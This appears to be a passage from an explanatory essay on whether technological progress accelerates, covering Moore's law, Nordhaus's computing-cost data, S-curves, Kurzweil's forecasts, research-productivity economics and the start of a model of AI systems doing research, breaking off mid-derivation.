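No, the history of computing shows about eighty years of very fast growth, at a pace that has both risen and fallen. Engineers have replaced one computing technology with another several times. These replacements are the best evidence for step 4 of the accelerating-change argument, but they don't guarantee that another will follow.

### What Moore's law says

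Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. It doesn't cover chip speed or explain why the growth happens. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components manufacturers could most cheaply fit on a chip had doubled every year, and he expected this to continue. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

Even the doubling time varies from one account to another. Modis credits a popular 18-month version to the Intel executive David House, while *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), credits it to Moore himself. Kurzweil says that every two years the number of transistors doubles and the circuits also become twice as fast, so computing power quadruples. Over twenty years, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by about a million, every 18 months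 by about 10,000, and every two years by about 1,000.

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi made this a general objection in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002). He argued that people had stretched the law from chip manufacturing to processor speed, economics and social change, and that its common versions didn't match the historical record. Kurzweil replied in 2003 that computation, communications and miniaturization had all grown exponentially anyway. His argument doesn't need Moore's law, since he prefers to measure computing speed per dollar, but then his evidence for that wider trend can't depend on Moore's law.

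### A century of machines

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines span five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors to integrated circuits. He used them as evidence for his double exponential. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

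The graph warrants caution. Kurzweil chose the machines because they were famous. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists hobbyists' web chronologies and a magazine article among the sources for a later version of the graph. He also changed what he was counting. From 2000 onwards, his figures assume the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his own estimate, that change alone is equivalent to about six years of progress.

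Nordhaus collected price and performance figures for 253 devices and expressed their speed relative to a person calculating by hand. He estimated that the computing a dollar buys rose by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Because no single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, he chained several tests together. As a check, a colleague timed a Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times as fast by the chained index, a small gap for a comparison over such a wide range.

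His yearly rates translate into these doubling times:

| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear growth |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The biggest change in computing's rate of improvement came around 1944. By another of Nordhaus's estimates, computing improved by about 3% a year before the 1940s, probably much like the rest of the economy. In a contest in Tokyo in 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. Nordhaus warns that his early figures may contain large errors, and he counts operating costs as well as the purchase price. Still, his results don't support Kurzweil's claim of a steady doubling every three years from 1910.

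After 1945, doubling times lengthened for four decades, dropped sharply and then lengthened slightly. Growth was faster after 1985 than before, so the record shows some acceleration. But it came in two jumps, with a slowdown between them that Nordhaus could not explain.

### Is a plain exponential ruled out?

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) put this question to a formal test. They used six series on the performance and cost of data storage, data transmission and calculation. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-breaking devices, so that the series would show the best technology available at each date.

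The curve they fitted is another form of the solution to the feedback equation dA/dt = kA^p. In all six series, the estimate of p was above 1 by a statistically significant margin, which is the hyperbolic case, so they could reject a single exponential.

Two other curves fitted about as well as the hyperbola, so its good fit is not strong support for a runaway. One was Kurzweil's double exponential, which never reaches infinity. The other was a slow exponential followed by a fast one. On a score that penalises extra parameters, this pair of exponentials beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, but the margins were too small to settle which curve fits better. The dates at which the hyperbola reaches infinity were also too uncertain to be useful.

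The three curves lie close together over the years with data and then diverge widely. A single jump in the growth rate around the Second World War would be enough to make a plain exponential fail the test, and one jump doesn't imply another. Nagy and colleagues have doubts about the two-exponential curve, because if one change of trend is allowed, there is no reason to rule out more. The six series were also published in 2006, so the test could not include later data.

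### The slowdown after 2005

Until about 2004, chip makers could double the number of transistors on a chip of a given size without producing more heat, because the power a chip used depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. When it ended, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began putting several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help with work that can be split into parallel parts, but much less with a single long calculation.

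Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They followed ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games and now do most of the computing for AI. Their estimates imply these doubling times for computing per dollar:

| Chip | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
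| GPU | | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year figure is an average over four tests, and in one of them costs rose. On the test of how much whole-number work a many-core chip can do, the doubling time was 5.9 years. But every version shows a slowdown, and GPU progress also slowed.

The size of the overall slowdown in computing depends on how quickly users moved their work to GPUs, and Coyle and Hampton had no good data on that. The overall doubling time after 2015 was about 16 years if GPUs made up only 5% of the total by 2022, and 3.6 years if they made up half.

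More recent figures for AI chips show faster improvement. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. This average gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which used older data, found doubling times of 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years for those used in machine learning.

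So progress in AI chips may have sped up again, although three years is a short period. It is still slower than the progress Nordhaus measured for computing as a whole between 1985 and 2006, and Kurzweil's formula gives a doubling time of less than 11 months by 2025. The comparison is rough because the measures differ. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that its chart shows theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the cost of electricity and cooling. AI developers often use less precise arithmetic, which runs faster, and they benefit from better software, which chip prices don't reflect.

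### Why early data hide the ceiling

Modis argues that there are no lasting exponentials in nature or technology, "only S-curves". The standard S-curve comes from the logistic equation:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

X is the quantity that grows, M is its ceiling and a is the growth rate at the start. While X is much smaller than M, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The growth rate has halved by the time X reaches half of M, and it falls toward zero as X approaches M.

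The table shows how a hypothetical technology that starts at 1 and initially doubles every two years would grow with no ceiling, with a ceiling of 10,000 and with a ceiling of a million.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31.9 | 32.0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 | 511,856 |

After ten years the three paths differ by less than half a percent. After twenty, the technology with the lower ceiling is 9% behind, but by year 40 one path is a hundred times as high as another. Real measurements of computing are rarely good enough to reveal a gap of 9%. When Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 machines, the yearly improvement was 46% on one and 27% on the other.

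A good exponential fit doesn't show that there is no ceiling. Modis shows, for example, that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as an S-curve does. The two curves diverged only after that, when the total had reached about a fifth of the S-curve's ceiling. Even someone who is sure that a ceiling exists can't work out its height from the early data.

His own forecasts illustrate the second problem. In 2012 he wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans are now online. For Moore's law, he had to impose a ceiling, which he assumed the curve would reach by the late 2020s. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise at most eightfold. Intel's largest processor in 2012 had about three billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80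 billion. The H100 is a different kind of chip, but it shows that manufacturers could go well beyond his ceiling.

Modis's estimates for world population differ even more. His S-curve for figures since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, while the one for the twentieth century alone was already flattening. He is probably right that every technology has a ceiling, but we can't infer much from that about when any particular one will reach it.

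### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth in any single technology ends, and in 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He argues (step 4) that a successor would continue the exponential growth, as had already happened at least four times in computing.

In principle, computing power can keep growing exponentially even if each technology levels off, provided that better ones keep replacing it. If each new technology has a ceiling 100 times as high as the last and engineers introduce one every 13 years, computing power doubles about every two years in the long run. The doubling time rises to about four years if replacements come every 26 years, or if they still come every 13 years but raise the ceiling only tenfold. For the growth rate to keep rising, replacements would have to come at ever shorter intervals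 or raise the ceiling by ever larger factors.

Evidence for that has to come from the history of replacements, which is short, rather than from the shape of an S-curve. Nordhaus's devices include relay machines from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979, and microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Each successor was working before the old technology disappeared. But all three changes took place within about thirty years, and nothing has replaced the microprocessor in the more than fifty years since.

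*Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) draws a bolder conclusion from the same kind of chart, that the pace of innovation doesn't depend on the economy, since neither the Great Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term path. Nordhaus's data suggest otherwise, because the largest change in the record came during the Second World War.

Modis raises a different objection, that a chain of small S-curves can itself form one large S-curve. In his model, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter as it approaches its ceiling. Products that replace one another faster and faster could therefore mean that the whole field is nearing its limit. Kurzweil reads the same observation the opposite way, and it fits both readings. But Modis's pattern is symmetrical, so life cycles are also short near the start of the large curve, and an observer must already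 know which half the industry is in to interpret them.

### A successor at a bearable cost

Kurzweil thought it was obvious that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would succeed flat chips. Manufacturers now stack some memory and processor chips, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Computing per dollar kept rising mainly because of the move to GPUs, which also use silicon transistors but arrange them for parallel work.

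GPUs are in a sense a successor to CPUs, and they were ready at the right time, but they only help with some tasks. Training an AI model can be divided into millions of small calculations that a GPU can do at once. A program in which every step depends on the one before gains little from a GPU, so it still relies on CPUs, which are improving more slowly.

A successor also has to be affordable. Nagy and colleagues quote a 2004 estimate by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. At that rate, it would rise about a hundredfold in twenty years. Manufacturers can afford this only as long as they sell enough chips, and they also need more and more researchers.

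Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster when more speed became too expensive. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958, cruised at about 600. Jet engines had replaced propellers, just as one technology replaces another in Kurzweil's chart. Airliners now fly slightly slower than the 707. Had speed kept growing as it did between 1936 and 1958, they would travel at about 18,000 miles an hour, fast enough to go into orbit.

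A successor, Concorde, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But it burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land, so few routes could support it. Airlines stopped far short of the physical limit on speed because going faster cost more than most passengers would pay.

A chart of a successful technology tends to hide the possibility that a replacement will fail. Computing became famous for its exponential growth because each replacement arrived, and a field where one failed would not have produced a century-long curve. The succession in computing is real, but people picked it out after the fact from many technologies, some of which stalled.

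Growth can also restart after it seems to have ended. US oil production peaked in 1970 and declined for decades, until companies learned to extract oil from shale by hydraulic fracturing. Annual output passed the old peak in 2018. Someone who declared the S-curve complete in 2000 would have made the same mistake as someone who expected supersonic airliners everywhere. Both relied on the curve, which couldn't show whether a successor technology would arrive at a price people were willing to pay.

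### Kurzweil's forecasts

If Kurzweil's law gave reliable dates, that would be evidence for it. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he listed many predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions. They found about half of those for 2009 to be right, which Armstrong considered good for forecasts made ten years ahead. The predictions for 2019 did much worse. Across 105 statements, 34 volunteers judged the prediction plainly false in more than half of their verdicts. Kurzweil had expected keyboards to be rare by then and nanotube circuits to be common.

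Independent scoring matters because many of Kurzweil's predictions are vague enough for a generous reader to count as correct. His hardware forecasts are easier to check. In the 2001 essay, he estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would match it by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy the same capacity around 2023.

Supercomputers reached that speed in 2012, two years later than he predicted. The $1,000 forecast was much further off. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in late 2022, cost about $1,600 and could perform about 8 × 10^13 calculations a second in 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 400 times less per dollar than he predicted. The card is about eight times as fast in the less precise arithmetic common in AI, but that is still nearly 50 times less per dollar than the forecast. If computing per dollar doubles every 1.7 years,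 closing this smaller gap will take between nine and ten years.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil expects AI to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He puts the Singularity in 2045, when he thinks people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

Many researchers found the 2029 date outlandish when he first proposed it. At the end of 2026 it looks plausible for most intellectual work, where AI systems already match or outdo specialists at many tasks. It looks less likely if "everything" includes physical work such as plumbing or nursing.

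He was also partly right about the method. The 2001 essay predicted that computers would learn to read on their own in the 2010s, and that people would then have them read all the world's literature. This fairly describes how developers train language models today. However, he thought the most compelling route to human-level software was to scan the brain in detail, with the help of tiny robots in its blood vessels, and copy its design. AI developers have not needed to do that.

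Even if human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will be weak evidence for his computing curve, because the computing power a dollar buys has fallen well below it. Developers have compensated with better software and far more spending on computers, and that spending can't grow faster than the economy forever.

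## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

New ideas are getting harder to find in most fields that economists have measured. A technology keeps the same growth rate only if more and more people work on improving it. This is the main objection from diminishing returns, and it threatens step 3 of the accelerating-change argument, because a runaway requires the growth rate to rise. Economists still disagree about whether a shortage of ideas also explains slow growth in the economy as a whole.

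### More researchers, no faster growth

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, the growth rate of technology was proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling the number of researchers should have doubled the growth rate. But the economist Charles Jones (1995) pointed out in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States had risen about fivefold since the early 1950s, while output per person grew no faster than before.

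Jones kept the idea that research drives growth but changed the equation:

dA/dt = dL^a A^(1−b)

Here A is again the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the d in front of L is a constant. The exponents a and b stand for two ways in which research can yield less:

- The exponent a allows for duplicated effort. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If a is 1/2, they make only 41% more, because some of them discover the same things at the same time.
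- The exponent b allows for the fact that people use up the easiest ideas first. Earlier discoveries also help with later ones, and b reflects the balance. If b is 0, the help is just strong enough to keep the growth rate constant. If b is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds more as technology advances, but a smaller percentage. If b is above 1, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms.

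Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of dL^a/A^b. If b is above 0 and the number of researchers is constant, the growth rate falls as A rises. In the terms used earlier, the feedback exponent p is 1 − b.

Suppose that technology starts out growing at 2% a year and that researchers never duplicate each other's work, so a is 1:

| b | Growth rate after 50 years with the same number of researchers | Researchers needed by then to keep growth at 2% |
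|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | the same number |
| 0.2 | 1.7% | 1.2 times as many |
| 1 | 1% | 2.7 times as many |
| 3 | 0.5% | 20 times as many |

The growth rate of technology stays constant only if L^a rises as fast as A^b. It then equals a/b times the growth rate of the number of researchers. If a is 1 and b is 1/2, for example, technology can grow at 2% a year as long as the number of researchers grows at 1%. Exponential growth in this model therefore requires an exponentially growing number of researchers.

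### Eighteen times the effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how quickly research productivity has fallen. They measured productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as R&D spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives an "effective number of researchers". If they had used spending alone, a rise in researchers' pay would have looked like a rise in effort.

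The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the effective number of researchers producing each doubling rose 18-fold. An average researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

They found declines almost everywhere they looked. The last column shows the value of b that their estimates imply if a is 1:

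| Field | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.2 |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 years | 2.2 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 years | 3.1 |

Research productivity fell fastest in chips, even though chips have the lowest b, because chips improved so much faster than anything else. Each doubling of chip density raised the number of researchers needed for the next doubling by only about 14%. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity made it more than eight times as hard to keep up the same growth rate.

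Across the whole economy, research effort rose about 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while productivity growth roughly halved. Crops show a similar pattern. Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the general conclusion but reports that US crop yields grew by a steady 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009 while research effort rose between 6-fold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

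Yields are an imperfect measure, because a worse climate or new pests could hold them down even if breeders do as well as ever. A review by the OECD reports that broader measures of American agricultural technology also show a slowdown, and that climate and pests don't easily explain it. There are exceptions, as the title of Clancy's review, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, suggests. Research productivity rose for cotton, using the wider of two measures of research effort.

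Bloom and colleagues measured progress in medicine by the years of life that better treatment saved. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. The number of new drugs per dollar of research also fell for decades, although that decline stopped around 2010, at least for a time.

### What the chip result does to step 2

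Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, even though better chips were helping engineers design the next ones. Researchers in 2014 had far better computers than their counterparts in 1971, but each added much less to the growth rate.

The feedback in step 2 is real, but on these figures p is about 0.8, slightly below the 1 needed for exponential growth. Companies made up the difference by hiring. Jones's equation with a = 1 implies that if the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, chip density would have risen roughly a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. The doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight by then.

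The straight line on the logarithmic graph depended on an industry that could double its research effort every ten years, not on the technology alone. That is a problem for anyone who extends the curve into the future.

The estimate of an 18-fold rise in chip research effort is uncertain because research effort is hard to measure. An early draft of the study put the rise at more than 75-fold. Official statistics probably also omit more of the research from earlier decades, when small workshops kept few records and companies had less tax incentive to label work as research. Correcting for this would shrink the rise. But it would disappear completely only if the statistics had omitted 17 of every 18 chip researchers in 1971, which is hard to believe of a young industry with a few well-known firms.

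Duplicated effort may account for part of the decline. If a is 1/2, useful work grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so 18 times as many researchers do about 4.2 times as much useful work. Research productivity would have fallen 4.2-fold because of duplication and another 4.2-fold because ideas got harder to find, but the industry would still have needed 18 times as many researchers.

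Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises a different objection: it questions why anyone should expect a researcher to produce a constant percentage improvement. The average researcher in 2014 added roughly 190,000 times as many components to each chip as the average researcher in 1971. Counting components may well be a fairer way to judge the researchers, but the accelerating-change argument is about percentages.

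The pattern extends beyond the United States. In a follow-up cited by Nintil, a blog on science and economics, Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and found declines there too.

### The burden of knowledge

In a 2009 paper on the "burden of knowledge", the economist Benjamin Jones proposed a reason for the decline. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by specialising, which means they can do less alone and need larger teams.

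American patent records show all of these responses. Over the last quarter of the twentieth century, inventors came to file their first patent at an older age, move between fields less often and work in larger teams. In a study of Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors, Jones found that the age at which they made their great contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

The evidence fits the theory, but some of it could have other causes. Universities may have lengthened training for their own reasons, and funders may prefer older scientists. Researchers also don't have to learn everything their predecessors did. A student today learns calculus in a few months without repeating the work that led Newton to it, and a new field has little literature to master. The burden grows only if the frontier advances faster than teachers and textbooks can shorten the time needed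 to reach it.

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, made a similar argument against Kurzweil in a 2011 article with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* summarises his "complexity brake" as the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Allen thought that programmers would need a deep scientific understanding of human thought before they could build a machine to match it, and that faster computers would not give them that understanding.

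Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be endlessly complex, because its design has to fit into the human genome, which he said compresses to about 50 million bytes. This doesn't really answer Allen, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. A better answer is that AI developers have since reached specialist level at many tasks without the theory of the mind that Allen thought they would need. The brake may well be real in neuroscience, but Allen was wrong that it stood in the way of AI.

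Interconnects also supports the brake by repeating an older claim that patents per person peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined ever since. The claim is out of date, at least for the United States, where the patent office granted about 157,000 patents for inventions in 2000 and 354,000 in 2019. The number per person is now well above its nineteenth-century peak. Whether patents are a good measure of ideas is discussed below.

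### Has science itself slowed down?

The AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argued in *The Singularity is not coming* that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then, according to his sources, grew about tenfold every 50 years. Yet he didn't think that physics had advanced more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Computers were a million times faster in 2012 than in 1960, but most of the best-known algorithms still dated from the 1960s and 1970s.

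He supported this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 units of effort, and pick the discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher gets 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

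The numbers don't fit the exponential decline Chollet describes, because the second researcher achieves 61% less than the first, but the third only 21% less than the second. With his assumptions, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort until about two thirds of the available impact is gone. (That rule predicts totals of 1,133 and 1,387 after the second and third researchers, and his figures add up to 1,111 and 1,357.) If the number of researchers grew exponentially, total impact would therefore also grow exponentially for a while, at half their growth rate, and then stop growing when the field had no impact left to achieve. The model shows diminishing returns but doesn't produce linear progress.

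His remaining argument is his reading of history, which has no unit for measuring progress. Nobody can say whether quantum mechanics was a larger step than the structure of DNA plus the laser. His AI example also soon became outdated. He wrote in August 2012 that AI had made slow, linear progress since the 1950s, and within months a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning.

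Chollet later added a note pointing readers to a 2018 article in which Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen tried to measure what he had described. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. Physicists rated the discoveries of the 1910s to 1930s highest. In chemistry and in medicine, later work did slightly better than earlier work, but the improvement was far smaller than the growth in the number of scientists. The comparison probably favours the past somewhat, because the importance of older discoveries has had longer to become clear.

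Citations offer a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk scored the disruptiveness of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on a scale from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it but not the works in its reference list, because it has apparently replaced them. It scores lower if they cite those works too, because it has built on them. From 1945 to 2010, the average score of papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, but the average fell because the number of other papers grew so much.

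A group led by Vincent Holst replied in 2024 that the decline is an artefact of the data. A paper with no references scores 1, because nobody can cite it together with works it doesn't list. The databases contain many such entries, mostly because they failed to record the papers' references. Those gaps are more common for older papers, so the average score falls over time as the records improve. The group also found that a plotting error had hidden these entries in the original charts, and that even randomly shuffled citations reproduce the decline.

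Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a decline remains when they leave out the papers without references. The decline may be real, but the headline figure of more than 90% is unreliable. Papers also list more references than they used to, which makes them more likely to cite an earlier paper along with its predecessors. The dispute has limited bearing on whether ideas are getting harder to find, because the evidence from chips, crops and drugs doesn't use citations.

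### Growth by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon questions whether productivity ever grew exponentially. He studies total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital doesn't explain, which economists often use as a measure of technology. If its 1947 level in the United States is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That increase amounted to growth of 2.45% in the first year but only about 0.9% by 2019.

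A straight line and a slow exponential look almost alike over a few decades, so Philippon compares how well they forecast productivity. He imagines two economists using data from 1947 to 1983 to predict productivity up to 2019. One assumes it grows by a constant percentage each year, and the other assumes it grows by a constant amount. The second economist's forecast is far more accurate, while the first sees an unexplained slowdown. Philippon then compares ten-year forecasts for 23 countries since 1890. The constant-amount model is more accurate in every country, and the exponential model's errors are 30% to 60% larger.

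On this account, people still get richer by growing amounts, because businesses also invest in more machinery as productivity rises. But the percentage growth rate drifts towards zero, which is the opposite of what step 3 requires.

The result fits Jones's equation. If b is 1, a constant number of researchers raises technology by a constant amount each year. Since the number of researchers grew many times over, b must be above 1 for the economy as a whole, unless the added researchers mostly duplicated existing work. Bloom and colleagues estimate b at 3.1, which agrees with this.

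A critique that readers cite in an online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* finds that exponentials do better over longer periods if the comparison is fair. It attributes the straight line's success in recent data mostly to what each model assumes about random errors. A follow-up that uses a different statistical method, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again favours constant amounts for the United States, even when the researchers start out thinking them unlikely. (This Jones is Callum Jones, a third economist of that name.)

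The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Philippon doesn't think one straight line covers all of history. He finds that the amount added each year jumped in Britain sometime between 1650 and 1700 and again around 1830, and in the United States around 1930, after factories and homes had adopted electricity. Between the jumps, growth was roughly linear. The jumps resemble Hanson's growth modes, and an exponential drawn through several of them would fit fairly well. Growth could run away if the jumps kept getting closer together. The gaps between these jumps were about 155 and 100 years, but the data show no further jump in the nine decades after 1930.

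### Fewer ideas, or weaker markets?

When growth per researcher falls, Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas have become harder to find. But an idea raises productivity only after a company has turned it into a product and customers have bought it. Asterisk gives the example of seed companies breeding better and better varieties that farmers don't buy. Yields would stagnate, and by this method the breeders' research would appear to have become less productive.

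In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues try to separate the two stages. They linked US patents to records of every American firm over 45 years to measure how many patents firms get for their research spending and how much firms with more patents grow.

Asterisk reports no general decline in firms' ability to turn R&D into inventions. The average firm's number of patents per dollar of R&D has risen by about 50% since 1977, though the data are too variable to be sure of the increase. The number of breakthrough patents per dollar has tripled. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, as with the telephone and the typewriter. The link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth also held fairly steady, but the productivity growth that patents don't account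 for declined.

An article in Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets. It cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the productivity of individual American firms kept improving as before, but the more productive firms no longer gained market share as they once did. There is no settled explanation for this change. Large companies may be better at keeping rivals out, or regulation may make it harder for new companies to enter.

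A second study of government data points in a similar direction. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds that research by American manufacturers had a growing effect on their output between 1976 and 2018, but that the results went out of date faster as competitors overtook them. A firm's research can therefore keep improving and still give it little lasting advantage.

This considerably weakens the case that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy, because the 5.1% yearly decline mixes research with everything else that affects growth, and some of it probably comes from markets. It hardly weakens the evidence from chips. Bloom and colleagues counted components on chips that manufacturers made, and customers bought each new generation eagerly, so a failure to sell good ideas can't explain why each doubling took more researchers.

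Patents are also a doubtful measure of new ideas. Chollet dismissed them as merely reflecting how many people work in a field. American courts and lawmakers strengthened patent rights from the early 1980s, and companies responded by filing more. The breakthrough measure guards against a flood of trivial patents, but it relies on similarities in wording, and a patent that many others resemble may just have come early in a fashionable area.

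Even taken at face value, the findings of Fort and colleagues are not enough to support step 3. They relate productivity growth to the growth of a firm's patents. If that relationship holds in general, steady productivity growth requires a steadily rising number of patents. With a roughly constant number of patents per dollar, it also requires steadily rising research spending, which is close to what Jones described in 1995.

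### When effort outruns difficulty

Technological progress could still accelerate even if new ideas are getting harder to find. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that readers often read more into Bloom and colleagues' paper than it contains. Bloom and colleagues measure how fast research productivity falls, but growth also depends on how fast research effort rises.

In Jones's equation, the growth rate of technology rises whenever *a* times the growth rate of research effort is greater than *b* times the growth rate of technology. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 3 and technology grows at 1% a year. If research effort grows at exactly 3% a year, technology keeps growing at 1%. Technology growth speeds up if research effort grows faster than 3%, and slows down if research effort grows more slowly.

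A one-off surge of hiring would produce only a temporary acceleration, because faster growth uses up easy ideas faster. For a lasting one, better technology has to bring in more researchers by itself. If each 1% improvement in technology leads to c% more researchers, L is proportional to A^c, and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + ac − b

This is above 1 if ac is greater than b. More researchers can therefore make up for ideas getting harder to find, and hyperbolic growth is possible even when b is large.

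For most of history, ac may well have been greater than b. In Kremer's population model, where everyone is a potential inventor, c is about 3. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* makes the same point without algebra. It argues that because growth has sped up over the long run, people's ability to find ideas must generally have increased faster than the difficulty of finding them. The post treats the slowdown of the last fifty years as an exception.

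Since the demographic transition, better technology no longer leads to larger populations. Richer countries have kept research effort growing by moving a larger share of workers into it, and that can't continue indefinitely. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers who do R&D tripled from about 0.25% in 1950 to 0.75% in 1993. If the share kept tripling at that pace, every worker would be a researcher before 2190. China has added millions of researchers in recent decades and other countries could follow, but this only postpones the limit.

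That leaves machines as a possible source of new researchers. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains why their effect on growth depends on whether Bloom or Fort is right. If growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, a large supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. If growth is slow because markets fail to spread good ideas, many of the new discoveries won't spread either.

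## Can AI that does research overcome diminishing returns?

AI that does research can in principle overcome diminishing returns, but today's AI probably doesn't yet. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI software enlarges the research workforce without any hiring, so progress can speed up even while ideas get harder to find. Estimates differ on whether this effect is large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a calibration from September 2026, the feedback from better AI to faster research is a little over half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration would require, and even that figure is probably too high.

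### When the researchers are software

In Jones's equation, dA/dt = dL^a A^(1−b), the researchers L come from outside the model, because companies hire them. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let K be the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Doubling K lets a company run twice as many of them. Doubling A does the same, because each copy then needs half as much computing power. The workforce is therefore proportional to K × A, and the equation becomes, up to a constant,

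dA/dt = dK^a A^(1+a−b)

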